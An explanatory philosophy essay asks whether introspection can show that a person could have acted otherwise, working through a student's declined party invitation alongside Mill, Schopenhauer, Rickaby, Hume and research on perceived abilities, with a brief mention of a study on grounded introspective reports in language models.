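# Can introspection show that one could have acted otherwise?

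## The question and the distinctions it depends on

After making a choice, people often feel certain that they could have made a different one. Philosophers have cited this certainty as evidence for free will for centuries; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives Augustine and the medieval theologian John Duns Scotus as two of many examples. Others have doubted that introspection could reveal this. They hold that people can notice what they want and what they decide, but have to infer or assume that a second option was really available. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "I could have done otherwise" can mean several things.

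A student is studying for an exam when a friend calls to invite her to a party that evening. Her first impulse is to accept. She thinks about the exam, then about who will be at the party, then about the two chapters she has not opened, and she declines. The next morning she says, "I could have gone."

### What the student may be reporting

She may be describing how things seem to her as she speaks. When she thinks back to the call, she feels that going was open to her. The *feeling of freedom* is this experience, during or after a choice, that more than one option is or was open to the person choosing.

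Or she may be reporting a memory that she hesitated, pictured the party and weighed it against the unread chapters. Or she may be stating a belief about an ability, as she might say that she can swim. She knew the way, had the bus fare, and has gone out before on evenings when she ought to have been working. Or, most ambitiously, she may be claiming that when she declined at seven o'clock, it was still possible for her to go to the party with everything exactly as it was at that moment, including her worry about the examination.

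She does not speak with the same authority on all of these. If it *seems* to her that going was open, nobody is well placed to contradict her. Her memory of deliberating is less reliable. She may have decided before her friend finished the sentence, and only later come to believe that she had weighed the options carefully. That would be *confabulation*, a false account of one's own reasons or actions, given without realizing that it is made up. Whether her belief about her ability is true depends on bus timetables as well as on her mind. And she could be honest, and right about every feeling she had, but still be wrong about what was possible at seven o'clock.

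### Introspection, observation and inference

*Introspection* is the way a person forms beliefs about their own present mental states without relying on outward behaviour. A student who notices a pang of regret is introspecting, but one who concludes that she is sorry from seeing her long face in a mirror is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three minimal conditions. The process must yield beliefs about a mind rather than things outside it, the mind must be one's own, and the mental states must be current or just past.

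The condition about time already limits what the student can claim. By the next morning, about fourteen hours have passed since she deliberated, so she can no longer introspect her deliberation. She can introspect her vivid memory of it, but whether that memory is correct is a separate question. She would have avoided this problem if she had said "I can go" at seven o'clock, with the phone in her hand.

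Many philosophers would add that introspection is direct, so a theoretical conclusion from the evidence of the senses does not count. They would also add that introspection detects something, meaning that the mental state exists before the belief about it and the belief causally depends on that state. Both conditions are disputed. But anyone who claims that the student *finds* her freedom by looking inward seems to need the detection condition, because there must already be something to find.

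People also commonly think introspection gives them *privileged access*, a way of knowing their own states that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks. Suppose the student's flatmate sat across the table throughout the call and saw and heard everything she did. If she knows, by some means he does not have, that she felt tempted, she has privileged access to the temptation. It is much less clear that she has any such advantage over him in knowing whether she could have gone.

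In this debate, *observation* means awareness of something present to the mind, and *inference* means reaching a belief from other beliefs or memories, whether or not one notices doing so. An inference can be instant, so one cannot tell the two apart by how a belief arrives. Suppose a man at home hears a click and a scrape at the door and immediately believes that his wife is coming in. He would say that he heard her come in, but he heard only the sounds. The rest depends on what he knows about who has a key and when she finishes work. He took no conscious step from the sounds to the belief, because he has drawn the same conclusion many times before.

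The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that much of what people know about their own minds is like this. She calls this an "illusion of expertise", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection. A strong chess player seems simply to see that a move is good, and a doctor to see that a patient has cancer, because neither recognises the theorising involved. Gopnik holds that everyone is an expert at attributing mental states, so people mistake their conclusions about themselves for direct observations. Her evidence comes from child development. Children seem to become able to attribute a past false belief to themselves no earlier than they can attribute one to someone else. Other researchers dispute how much this shows. Even without her whole theory, there is a difficulty for the student, whose certainty may be an inference even though it comes at once and feels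 like seeing.

An inferred belief can still be true and well supported, and the man was probably right about his wife. But its being inferred changes where we should look for its support. If the student infers that she could have gone from the fact that she has gone on other evenings, her belief is as good as that record and her inference from it, and introspection adds nothing.

### Two senses of "could have"

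Philosophers usually associate free will with being able to do otherwise and with being the source of what one does. The student's claim "I could have gone" is about being able to do otherwise. Whether she had that ability depends on what sort of ability she means and, for one sort, on whether determinism is true.

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past together with the laws of nature fixes everything that happens, choices included. Peter van Inwagen defines it as the thesis that there is at any instant "exactly one physically possible future" (quoted in Sekatskaya and Schurz 2021). If determinism is true, the state of the world at seven o'clock, or even a thousand years earlier, left only one way for the evening to go, with the student at her desk. That does not mean she would have stayed in no matter what she thought. Thinking about the unread chapters may well have kept her at home,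 but the past and the laws would have fixed that thinking too. Nobody knows whether determinism is true. Quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will, current science does not decisively support the idea that the past settles everything people do.

To say that the student had a *conditional ability* to go to the party is to say that she would have gone if she had wanted or chosen to. The door was unlocked, the buses were running and her legs worked, so she would have got there if she had chosen to go. This ability is compatible with determinism, because supposing that she chose differently means supposing a slightly different past, and a different past can lead to a different future even in a deterministic world. Sekatskaya and Schurz trace this reading of "could have" to David Hume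 in 1748 and G. E. Moore in 1912, though Thomas Hobbes wrote in much the same terms in the 1650s.

A person can have the conditional ability and still be unable to act by any ordinary standard. The Stanford entry, building on an argument by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, describes an agoraphobic man called Luke whose condition makes it impossible for him even to choose to go outside. It may still be true that he would go out if he chose to, since he would make that choice only if the phobia had eased. If the student had been in Luke's state at seven o'clock, "I would have gone if I had chosen to" could have been true of her even though she was unable to go.

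*Unconditional ability* is more demanding. The student had it if she could have gone with the whole past, including her desires, and the laws of nature exactly the same. In other words, if the evening were replayed from the instant before she answered, with nothing changed, she could say yes. In a deterministic world every such replay must end the same way, so nobody there ever has an unconditional ability to do otherwise. If the student could know by introspection that she had this ability, she could therefore infer, without doing any experiments, that determinism is false, which physics has not established. Some will take that as a reason to doubt that she could know it by introspection, though it does not prove that she could not.

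A *compatibilist* holds that free will can exist even if determinism is true. On the older version, the student declined freely because she did what she wanted and nothing obstructed her. Freedom, on this version, requires only a conditional ability to do otherwise. Many later compatibilists have given up the simple conditional because of cases like Luke's. Some ask instead whether the student's way of deciding was responsive to reasons, so that a good enough reason to go could have changed her decision.

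A *libertarian*, in the non-political sense, holds that people have free will and that free will requires some choices to be undetermined. If the student's choice at seven o'clock was one of these, nothing in the past, including her character and her worry, had settled what she would say. Libertarians reason that neither the remote past nor the laws of nature were up to her, so if her answer followed from the two together, it was not up to her either. Some sceptics about free will accept the libertarian's requirement but deny that anyone meets it.

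The parties can therefore agree about what the student felt and still disagree about whether the feeling was *veridical*, that is, whether it presented things as they were. If she felt only that she would have gone had she chosen to, the feeling is veridical on most evenings, whether or not determinism is true. But if she felt that she had an unconditional ability to go, the feeling is always wrong in a deterministic world.

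### What it would take to certify the report

Introspection *certifies* the student's report only if the report is accurate, depends on the fact she reports, and would have been different had that fact been different. Suppose someone asks the flatmate whether the student stayed in that evening, and he correctly says yes. If he was out himself and guessed, he was right by luck. Now suppose he was at home and says yes because he saw her at her desk, but he is loyal and would have said the same had she slipped out. His answer is true and comes from what he saw, but it does not certify that she stayed in, because he would have given it either way.

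Research on language models sets similar requirements. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, starts from the problem that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. Lindsey therefore requires a model's description of its internal state to be both accurate and "grounded", meaning that it causally depends on the state and would change if the state were different. If a model correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it was trained to, its description is accurate but not grounded. Lindsey also requires that the state influence the description inside the model, not through the model reading its own earlier output, which rules out the equivalent of learning from the mirror that one is sorry.

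Whether introspection supports the student's report depends on which fact she is reporting. Suppose she is reporting the conditional ability, but the street door had jammed at six and nobody noticed until midnight. She could not have got to the party however much she wanted to, yet the next morning she would have said "I could have gone" just as confidently. So introspection does not fully establish even this modest claim, since part of it concerns her surroundings. It might do better with the part that concerns her, for instance that no phobia would have stopped her.

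For introspection to show that she had the unconditional ability, her certainty would have to come from the openness of the choice itself, and she would have to lack that certainty on an evening when the past had settled her choice. It is not obvious how an option she never took could affect what she believes, and anyone who thinks introspection shows her report to be true needs to explain how it could.

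Giving a claim some support is much easier than certifying it. A report supports a claim if the report is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Say the flatmate always answers "she stayed in" when she did, and gives the same answer half the time when she did not. His answer is then twice as likely if she stayed in, so it doubles the odds that she did. Someone who began at even odds should move to two to one, a probability of two thirds. His answer would certify that she stayed in only if he never gave it when she was out. *Libertarianism as Explanatory Hypothesis* describes a family of "psychological arguments" for free will with the weaker aim of support. Their starting point is the widespread conviction that one appears to oneself to be free, and their conclusion is that people probably are free.

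An *undercutting defeater* is information that removes the support a piece of evidence gave for a conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. For example, anyone who learns that the flatmate would have given the same answer whether or not the student had stayed in should stop relying on that answer, though the student may still have stayed in.

In its most exact historical form, the question was about proof. In 1837 the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences in Trondheim announced a prize for an essay answering *Num liberum hominum arbitrium e sui ipsius conscientia demonstrari potest?*, which Janaway (2009), in his *Introduction* to Schopenhauer's essays on ethics, translates as "Can the freedom of the human will be proved from self-consciousness?" Showing only that self-consciousness makes free will somewhat likelier would not have justified answering yes. Janaway (2012), in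 *Necessity, responsibility and character*, calls the question "apparently rather precise". The word "apparently" is fair, because the wording leaves open which kind of freedom the Society had in mind. One entrant could have written about a conditional ability and another about an unconditional one.

The Society received three dissertations, according to Steinsholt's *Arthur Schopenhauer Kan Menneskets frie Villie bevises af dets Selvbevidsthed?* On 26 January 1839 it awarded its gold medal to Arthur Schopenhauer, then a virtually unknown German philosopher. He had argued that self-consciousness cannot prove free will, because people cannot tell from it whether anything necessitates their willing. Later in the century the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people infer what they could have done from what they have done before.

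## Mill's argument that ability is inferred from past action

Mill set out his argument in chapter 26 of *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). He counted Hamilton, a Scottish philosopher, among the intuitionists, who held that people know certain truths about themselves and the world directly and infallibly. According to Ryan's *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy* (1979), Mill thought this doctrine protected prejudices, and that a reformer often had to show how a powerful feeling arose before he could question it. Mill treats the feeling of freedom in much this way. He accepts that people have the conviction, but traces it to inference rather than observation.

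### The steps of the argument

Mill first says what his opponents need to show. To be conscious of free will, one must be conscious, before deciding, that one is able to decide either way. For the student, that means at seven o'clock with the phone in her hand, and not the next morning. He then argues that nobody is conscious of any such thing:

1. People are conscious only of what they are doing or feeling.
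2. Being able to do something is neither doing it nor feeling anything.
3. So nobody is conscious of being able to do something.
4. People do know about some of their abilities, and they learn of them by having done the thing, or something similar.
5. Once this knowledge is familiar, people mistake it for consciousness.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 is too strong as Mill states it, because he says we "never" learn that we can do a thing except by inferring it from past action. A patient can learn from her surgeon that her leg will now bear her weight before she has stood on it. But Mill could easily widen the step to cover inference from any evidence about what one can do. Believing the surgeon is also an inference, so the example does not help the intuitionist.

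The wording of step 2 causes more trouble. Mill says that "consciousness is not prophetic", and he treats both what *will* be and what *can* be as things nobody is conscious of. Joseph Rickaby, a Jesuit philosopher who replied to Mill in 1906, rightly objected that "I can do a thing" does not mean "I shall do it". If the student had said "I can go" at seven o'clock, she would not have been making a forecast, and staying in would not have proved her wrong. But Mill's argument works without the slogan. An ability she has now but is not using is still not something she is doing or feeling. Saying that it exists in the present does not explain how she could be aware of it.

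*Mr. J. S. Mill on Free-Will and Necessity*, a hostile review in The Spectator from June 1865, tried to turn Mill's own slogan against him. Mill measured the strength of a motive by the pleasure or pain it promised. The reviewer answered that if the mind is not prophetic, nobody can know how much pleasure giving in to a motive will bring until they have given in. The objection fails because Mill meant the pleasure a person expects beforehand. The student can be conscious of expecting to enjoy the party without knowing whether she will. Similarly, Mill's argument allows that she can be conscious of *believing* that she is able to go, but he denies that she is conscious of the ability itself.

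### How the belief forms

Suppose that in her first term the student went to a party the night before a seminar. She knew what she was doing at the time and remembered it the next day. When another friend invited her to a party two weeks later, the occasion seemed much like the last one, so she believed she could go to this one too. She might then have given her reason, "I managed it before the seminar." After two years of such invitations, she no longer thinks of that evening or any other when the phone rings. Going just seems possible, and she cannot tell from the way this belief arises that it came from memory.

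Mill's favourite parallel was eyesight. He held that the eye takes in only a coloured surface, and that the viewer judges distance by comparing the size and faintness of the colours with how similar things looked when they were known to be near. On his account, people make this comparison so quickly that they don't notice it, and so they seem to see distance directly. Later experiments count against part of this view. Around 1960 the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk found that chicks less than a day old, placed on a sheet of glass that ran out over a drop, kept away from the deep side. Chicks that young have had very little time to learn about distance. Familiarity is therefore not the only explanation for a judgement made without felt reasoning, because the judgement can also be inborn.

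It is also unclear how Mill could know whether people observe their ability or infer it. He says that people cannot always tell what they observe from what they rapidly infer. If so, he cannot establish by introspection that the student is inferring, any more than she can establish that she is observing. He needs other evidence, which might come from cases where a person's present ability no longer matches their past record. A man who has sat for an hour with one leg folded under him may be sure that he can walk to the door, then get up and fall over because his leg has gone numb without his noticing. His confidence fitted the thousands of times he had stood up before, not the state of his leg, as one would expect if he was inferring. But this is only one kind of case, and it concerns the body. Someone could still hold that people are aware of their power to choose in a way that they are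 not aware of their legs.

Rickaby did hold something like this, but his account of how children come by the idea of free will is close to Mill's. A child of six or seven controls his temper one day and loses it the next. He remembers that he held back yesterday, and concludes that he might have held back today. Rickaby calls this an inference, and adds that there is no innate idea of free will and that "we learn to will as we learn to lift." But he thinks that reading one's present state in the light of a similar past is the beginning of a genuine consciousness of freedom, whereas for Mill it would be a belief about the present based on past action.

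### What a record of choices supports

If the student infers her belief from her past actions, the belief is justified only as far as those actions support it. How far they support it depends on what kind of ability she means.

A *general ability* is a standing capacity to do a certain kind of thing. A pianist keeps her general ability to play while she is asleep, or on a mountain with no piano. A *specific ability* is what someone can do in the circumstances of a particular occasion. Unconditional ability is the strictest kind of specific ability. Doing something shows that one was able to do it then, but it does not always show a general ability, since a beginner may hit the bullseye with one dart and miss with the next fifty.

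Say the student had received ten similar invitations before the evening of the call and had declined eight. The two she accepted show she was able to go on those two evenings. Going to a party takes no great luck, so they are also good evidence that she has a general ability to accept an invitation and go. Suppose she was tired when she declined the eleventh invitation at seven o'clock. Could she have gone in exactly those conditions? At least two quite different processes could have produced her record.

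On one hypothesis, her answers are a matter of chance, and she has a one in five chance of accepting whatever state she is in. The probability that she accepts on exactly two evenings out of ten is then 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.30, where 45 is the number of ways to pick the two evenings.

On the other, she follows a fixed rule, whether or not she knows it. She goes if she is rested and stays in if she is tired. Suppose she is rested on one evening in five, at random. She accepts on just those evenings, so the probability of exactly two acceptances in ten is again about 0.30. Because that result is equally likely under either process, it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

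The two processes disagree about the eleventh evening. If someone could replay it again and again from the instant before she answered, the chance process would have her accept in about one replay in five. Under the rule she would decline every time, because she would be tired every time. So the same record fits a student who had an open alternative at seven o'clock and a student who had none. (Most libertarians would want more than the one-in-five chance, since they want her answer to be up to her.)

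A more detailed record would help only to a degree. Suppose she kept a diary and finds that she was rested on just two of the ten evenings, the same two on which she went out. The rule predicts exactly this. If she had been answering by chance, her two acceptances could have fallen on any of 45 pairs of evenings, so the chance of a match would be one in 45. Her diary would therefore favour the rule over chance by 45 to one, making it less likely that she could have gone.

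Or suppose she finds that she once went out when she was tired. That refutes the rule, but another can replace it, such as that she goes when she is rested or when the party is in her own street. No two of the evenings were alike in every respect, so a new rule can always be based on some difference between them. A rule revised like this may be implausible, and if she has to keep revising it, she may reasonably start to think that no rule holds. But she cannot eliminate every possible rule by adding evenings to the diary.

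Mill argued that human choices follow regularly from their causes. His evidence was that people predict one another's conduct better the more they know about one another. Rickaby replied that experience fits both Mill's view and the view that some acts do not follow rigidly from what came before, so nobody can prove determinism from experience. By the same reasoning, nobody can prove from past conduct that an act was free in Rickaby's sense.

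In a passage that The Spectator quotes, Mill himself relies on a record of past action. He says of choosing one thing while liking another better in itself, "I know that I can, because I know that I often do". This is good reasoning about a general ability, but having often done something doesn't show what was possible on a particular occasion. Records also go out of date. Rickaby thought that each time a man does a thing, he becomes a little less free not to do it the next time. If he was right, the student's eight refusals may have made refusing more natural to her, and an acceptance from two years ago is weak evidence about what she could do last night.

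### Why a later trial cannot test the earlier occasion

Suppose a student turned down a friend's invitation last week, and her flatmate doubts that she could have gone. To prove it to him, she says yes at once the next time a friend rings, and leaves. She tells him this shows that she could have done the same last week.

Hume had described this demonstration in a footnote to his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). When someone denies that we are free and provokes us to try, he wrote, we feel that the will moves easily in every direction and even seems to form a faint image of itself on the side it did not take. When we try again and find that this image can become a real choice, we persuade ourselves that it could have become one the first time. But we overlook that "the fantastical desire of shewing liberty, is here the motive of our actions." The student wanted to win an argument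 with her flatmate on the second evening but not on the first, and that wish may be why she went out. Someone who followed the rule about tiredness, except on evenings when her freedom was in question, would have given the same demonstration.

This objection does not apply if nobody has mentioned freedom. Suppose a friend happens to ring on a similar evening a month later, the student is about as tired as before, and she goes. That is better evidence about evenings of that kind, and she might reasonably give up the simple rule about tiredness. But the evenings still differ, because she has now sat the exam, and she remembers staying in last time and perhaps regretting it. She could not remove the difference in memory even in principle, because any trial she recognised as a second trial would include a memory she did not have during the first.

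An outside experimenter with unlimited powers could do better by restoring the student and her surroundings to exactly their earlier state, including her memories, and letting her answer again. If she accepted in one run and declined in another, her answer had not been settled in advance. If she declined every time, the experimenter would learn less, because a student with a one-in-five chance of accepting would still decline every time in about 11 per cent of ten-run experiments. The experimenter would learn this by comparing the runs, which the student could not do because she would remember only one of them.

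The Spectator's reviewer thought that memory could supply the missing evidence. He accepted that Mill's reasoning would be good for a man who had no memory of acting otherwise on earlier occasions, when there was less pressure on his will. Most people do have such memories, but the lower pressure makes those occasions different from the one in question. A man who remembers refusing a drink when he was only slightly tempted has learned something about slight temptations, but not whether he could have refused last night, when he badly wanted one.

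### Rickaby's reply that one can at least try

Rickaby's main reply was that Mill had confused two things. In his example, a young man who is sure that he can swim jumps into a quarry pond and drowns. Rickaby says that the young man was conscious that he could *try* to swim, and inferred from past experience that trying would succeed. The inference was wrong, but the consciousness, according to Rickaby, was infallible, because it concerned only what depended on the young man and not on the water. On this view, Mill was right that "I can" is partly a conclusion about the world, but wrong to deny that it is also partly a report of present consciousness.

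The division is sensible and fits the earlier case of the jammed street door. There is also good reason to think that people have a special way of knowing what they are trying to do. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agents experience and knowledge* holds that someone acting intentionally knows at least what they are trying to do, without observing themselves as others can. Medical cases support this. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), described patients without feeling in a limb who tried to move it with their eyes closed while someone held it still. When they opened their eyes, they were astonished to find that it had not moved. Although they were wrong about the movement, they were apparently right that they had tried.

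All of this concerns trying that is actually going on, but Rickaby needs the student to be conscious that she *can* try to go at a moment when she is not trying. That is an ability she has not yet used. Placing the ability in her will rather than her legs makes the circumstances irrelevant, but Mill's second step still applies, just as it applied to going, because being able to try is neither trying nor feeling anything.

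"I can try" does not seem to be infallible either. Luke, the agoraphobic man from the earlier discussion, cannot choose to go outside. Suppose his condition came on recently and he has not yet had a reason to go out. Sitting in his armchair, he is sure he could at least try. Then the doorbell rings, and he finds he cannot bring himself to get up. His certainty came from the years when trying to go out was easy. Someone might answer that Luke could still try by making some smaller effort, perhaps by telling himself to stand. But if any inner effort counts as trying, however small, then being able to try to go out is much weaker than being able to choose to go out, and the student's claim was about choosing.

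Rickaby has a stronger point about abilities in use. He says that "I do", "I can" and "I am" are three sides of one truth, known together in present consciousness. When the student lifts a bag, she is aware of lifting it, and nobody lifts a bag without being able to, so she is aware of something that guarantees the ability. One could fairly call that being conscious of her power, and Mill's argument gives no good reason to refuse. Rickaby then says that the consciousness of power remains after the action has passed. But it is hard to see what remains apart from a memory of lifting and a belief that she could do it again, which is what Mill said she had. Also, the debate over free will is always about an ability that the person did *not* use. The student declined at seven o'clock. Even if her awareness of declining shows that she was able to decline, it does not show that she was also able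 to accept.

He may have felt some of this pressure, because he defended a more modest freedom. He granted Mill that at the instant of decision a person could not have chosen a different course, but he thought the person could have put off choosing, with nothing about the situation different. On this view the student could not have accepted at the moment she declined, but she could have said "let me think". This is perhaps easier to believe, since people often put off decisions. But the student's past delays show only that she can delay in general. They don't show whether she could have delayed this decision, at that instant and with the same thoughts in her head, because this is again something she did not do.

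### Whether people can perceive what they are able to do

Another way to resist Mill is to deny his second step and say that some abilities can be observed. People say they can see that a glass is fragile or that a branch will bear their weight. The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), used the term *affordances* for the possibilities for action that surroundings offer an animal. A chair affords sitting and a low wall affords stepping over, and Gibson held that animals perceive these possibilities directly, without inference.

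In 1984 William Warren showed pictures of stairs to short men and tall men, and asked which stairs they could climb normally, without using their hands. The tall men accepted higher steps, but both groups set the limit at about 88 per cent of their own leg length, which was also the limit that a mechanical model of the body predicted. They had judged accurately what they could climb without climbing it in front of the experimenter. If these judgements were perceptions, then people can perceive at least some facts about what they can do, and Mill was wrong to say that we are aware only of what is and never of what can be.

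Even when a possibility for action seems simply visible, seeing it may owe a good deal to experience. The psychologist Karen Adolph tested infants on slopes of varying steepness. Babies who had been crawling for some weeks had learned to refuse slopes that were too steep for them. When the same babies began to walk, they set off down slopes they had refused as crawlers, and the experimenters had to catch them. Their judgement took weeks of walking to recover. What an infant sees as possible therefore depends on its experience of moving in the same way, which is close to Mill's claim that we know how we are able to act as far as our experience reaches. Mill would have called the result an inference, while Gibson would have called it perception tuned by experience. In deciding how far to trust such a judgement, what we call it matters less than how often judgements of that kind have been right.

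Perceiving affordances would not help the student much. Warren's subjects judged how a step compared with a pair of legs. That comparison shows a general ability, or at most a conditional one, which would be the same whether or not determinism is true. A man can see that he could climb a stair if he chose to, whether or not his choice is open. Similarly, someone who sees that a glass is fragile sees that it would break if it were knocked hard enough, but not that this glass, which stood untouched on the shelf all last night, could have broken then with everything around it exactly as it was.

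In these cases, people also perceive something that lies partly outside them, so they don't learn it by introspection alone. The flatmate can see as well as the student can that the stairs are no obstacle to her. To defend the claim that the student observes her freedom by looking inward, someone would have to describe a similar perception of her own unused power to choose, and give some reason to think it is accurate. Researchers could compare people's judgments about stairs with what their bodies could manage, but nobody has found a way to make that comparison for a choice that was never made.

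### What the inferred belief is worth

Mill counts the inferred belief as knowledge. The student can know that she is able to go out on a weekday evening much as she knows that the last bus leaves at midnight.

That knowledge is supported only by past experience, and the support is weaker for occasions less like the past ones. The young man at the quarry had swum before, perhaps many times, and knew something about swimming, but presumably he had not swum in water like that. He may have felt just as able to swim at the edge of the quarry as at the edge of a pool, in which case he could not have recognized the danger from that feeling.

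If the student's certainty comes from her ten evenings, treating it as further evidence counts those evenings twice. Given her record, she would feel equally sure whether or not the eleventh evening was open, so feeling sure should not change our estimate of whether it was. The feeling could be of some use if she had forgotten the record, because a strong sense of being able to do something may be a sign that one has often done it. Even then, it could be worth no more as evidence than the forgotten evenings. A defender of observation has to deny that the record is the whole source of the feeling, and say what else produces it.

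Mill had a general reason to distrust strong feelings of this sort. In his *Autobiography*, in a passage that Ryan quotes, he complains that the intuitive philosophy lets "every intense feeling, of which the origin is not remembered" serve as its own justification. Forgetting where a belief came from makes it feel more like an observation but gives no new reason to hold it. Ryan doubts that this philosophy was as closely tied to conservative politics as Mill supposed, but Mill's complaint does not depend on that connection.

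In the same chapter, Mill also uses the example of a man deciding whether to commit murder to argue about what people are convinced of when they feel that they could have chosen differently. The student's two evenings out are good evidence that she could have gone, if she means that she would have gone had she wanted to. But if she means that she could have gone while wanting exactly what she did want, another hundred evenings out would make her feel surer without showing whether some fixed rule had settled her answer.

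## Whether the feeling means "I could have if I had wanted to"

The student might mean either of two things by "I could have gone", and her past evenings support one much better than the other. Which of the two she feels is a separate question. If she feels only that she would have gone had she wanted to, her feeling is no evidence against determinism. Schopenhauer and Mill both argued that libertarians cannot appeal to the feeling, but for different reasons, and Mill's claim is bolder.

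### Schopenhauer on doing and willing

Schopenhauer entered the Norwegian competition anonymously, so he could not rely on his published metaphysical system and began with definitions instead. In Janaway's 2009 translation, *Prize essay on the freedom of the will*, he calls freedom a negative concept, the absence of whatever hinders or restrains. A stream is free when no mountain or sluice holds it back. In this everyday sense, people are free when nothing stops them from doing what they will.

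This everyday definition breaks down when someone asks whether the will itself is free, because the question becomes whether people can will in accordance with their will. As Janaway explains, Schopenhauer thought this led to an absurd regress, since one could then ask the same about the second will. He therefore adopted the sense of "free" he thought the Society needed, in which willing is free if nothing makes it necessary. By "necessary" he meant following from a sufficient ground, such as a cause.

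He then says that people who look inward find decisions, wishes, hopes, fears, anger and grief, all of which he counts as movements of the will. The student would find her impulse to accept, her worry about the exam and her decision to decline. She would also know that she can do what she wills, since if she had willed to say yes into the phone, she would have said it. Schopenhauer thinks she is right about this, and that this ability is what most people mean when they call their will free.

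Schopenhauer imagines an ordinary person who is asked what their willing depends on and answers, "On nothing at all but me! I can will what I will". This answer doesn't establish a further freedom, because everyone wills what they will, whether or not something caused them to. The student can't tell by introspection what her own willing depends on. She is aware of thinking about the exam and of deciding to stay in, but not of whether the thought made the decision necessary.

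According to Schopenhauer, people without philosophical training easily confuse "I could have *done* either" with "I could have *willed* either". The first is true if it means that a person would have done whichever act she willed, but she has no way to check the second.

Schopenhauer's best-known example is a man standing in the street at six in the evening, after work. The man tells himself that he could go for a walk, to his club, or up the tower to watch the sunset. He could also go to the theatre, call on a friend, or even run out of the city gate and never come back. He thinks all this is entirely up to him, and that he is just as free when he goes home to his wife instead. Schopenhauer compares him to water that says it could make high waves, rush downhill, or boil away at 80 degrees (its boiling point on the Réaumur scale), but is staying in the pond of its own free will. Water does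 each of those things only when the right causes are present, and Schopenhauer says the same of the man.

Unlike a pond, the man can think about going to the theatre, and thinking about it may lead him to go. The comparison leaves this out, though Schopenhauer can allow for it, since he treats motives as causes that work through thought. A bigger problem is that the comparison rests on the assumption that the man's choices have sufficient causes. He cannot learn by looking inward whether they do.

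Schopenhauer argued separately for determinism. Following Kant, he held that every event we can experience follows necessarily from a cause, and he found no break in causation between stones, plants, animals and people. Someone who thinks that physics is indeterministic will reject this argument, but can still agree with him that the man cannot tell from self-consciousness whether anything determined that he would go home.

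### What people picture when they imagine acting otherwise

Schopenhauer held that people find nothing in themselves that answers the question, but Mill thought he did. In the passage that The Spectator quotes, Mill examines his consciousness and reports that he could have chosen the other course if he had preferred it, but not while he preferred the one he took.

Mill's example is a choice whether to commit murder. A man who decides against it may feel that he could have decided to kill. Mill says he can feel this only in the sense that he would have done so if he had had "a desire stronger than my horror of murder". More generally, Mill says that whenever we imagine having acted otherwise, we suppose that something was different beforehand, either in what we knew or in how much we desired or disliked something. The student who imagines having gone to the party would therefore be imagining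 that she had forgotten the unread chapters, say, or that she cared less about her mark.

Murder is a convenient example for Mill because most people have such a horror of killing that they can hardly picture themselves doing it while still feeling that horror. But suppose a shopper takes one of two identical tins of soup. She can easily imagine having taken the other, and she does not seem to need to imagine wanting it more. Mill could insist that some small thing must have been different, perhaps a glance to the left, but he would then be applying his theory to her instead of describing what she pictures. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, point out that libertarians tend to take close calls as their model of a free choice, while compatibilists tend to take decisions made with confidence, so each side may be describing its own examples correctly.

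Mill also overlooks the possibility that people suppose nothing either way about whether their desires were different. When the student imagines herself on the bus to the party, she may picture her coat and the rain on the window without thinking about how worried she was. That is not the same as picturing herself free of worry, just as imagining a man without thinking about his feet is not imagining him barefoot. So even if she doesn't picture her desires as different, she may not be picturing them as the same.

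*Phenomenal Abilities* (Deery, Bedke and Nichols, 2013) quotes a version of Mill's view that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum gave in 1952. He says we learn from the feeling only that we were able to act on our strongest desire, and that we could have acted otherwise "if a different motive had prevailed at the time". In his view, we don't learn that another action was possible with our circumstances and all our motives just as they were.

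If introspection shows nothing about what we could have done under the same conditions, it does not follow that it shows what we would have done under different ones. The second claim needs its own support. Saying that we would have acted otherwise if a different motive had *prevailed* is also close to trivial, since the motive that prevails is presumably the one we act on.

Other philosophers look inward and report the opposite. C. A. Campbell wrote in 1951 that he could not help believing it was up to him, "quite absolutely", which of two genuinely open possibilities he chose. Disagreements like this later led researchers to survey people who had no theory to defend.

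### Whether remorse reports a fact

The Spectator's reviewer thinks that Mill has described people making excuses. Weak men, he says, tell themselves that they would have acted better if they had known more or felt differently. But a man who faces what he did admits that, with his knowledge and character just as they were, "I might have willed it otherwise, and would not." The reviewer restricts this claim to cases in which a man sincerely believes himself guilty, and grants that people often do wrong without any real freedom to do otherwise.

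The reviewer also objects to Mill's word "preferred". If preferring a course only means choosing it, then Mill is saying that we could have chosen the other course if we had chosen it, which is a truism. If it means having a stronger desire for it, the reviewer thinks Mill is wrong, because the will can resist desire as a strong swimmer swims against the tide. Mill answers that conscience is itself a desire, the desire to do right, so a man who resists temptation is still acting on his strongest desire. The reviewer replies that conscience only shows us the right course, so calling it a desire is like calling a ship's compass the wind or steam that drives the ship.

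As evidence, he says that people who have struggled to do right and succeeded will emphatically deny that the motive they followed attracted them as much as the one they overcame. This counts against Mill's practice of measuring a motive's strength by the pleasure or pain it promises, but not against determinism, because something other than expected pleasure could have determined the outcome.

The appeal to remorse is harder to assess. Suppose a man promised to visit his sister in hospital, stayed at home to watch a football match, and heard the next morning that she had died in the night. He tells himself that he was tired and that nobody had told him how ill she was. Then he thinks, "No, I could have gone." Is he reporting something about what was possible that evening?

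Remorse depends on some beliefs about ability. If he found out that no trains had been running, he would still grieve, but he would probably blame himself less for her being alone. That suggests he cares whether he would have reached the hospital if he had set out, which is a question about conditional ability. It doesn't suggest that his remorse depends on whether earlier events had settled his decision to stay at home, which, unlike the train service, he has never been able to check.

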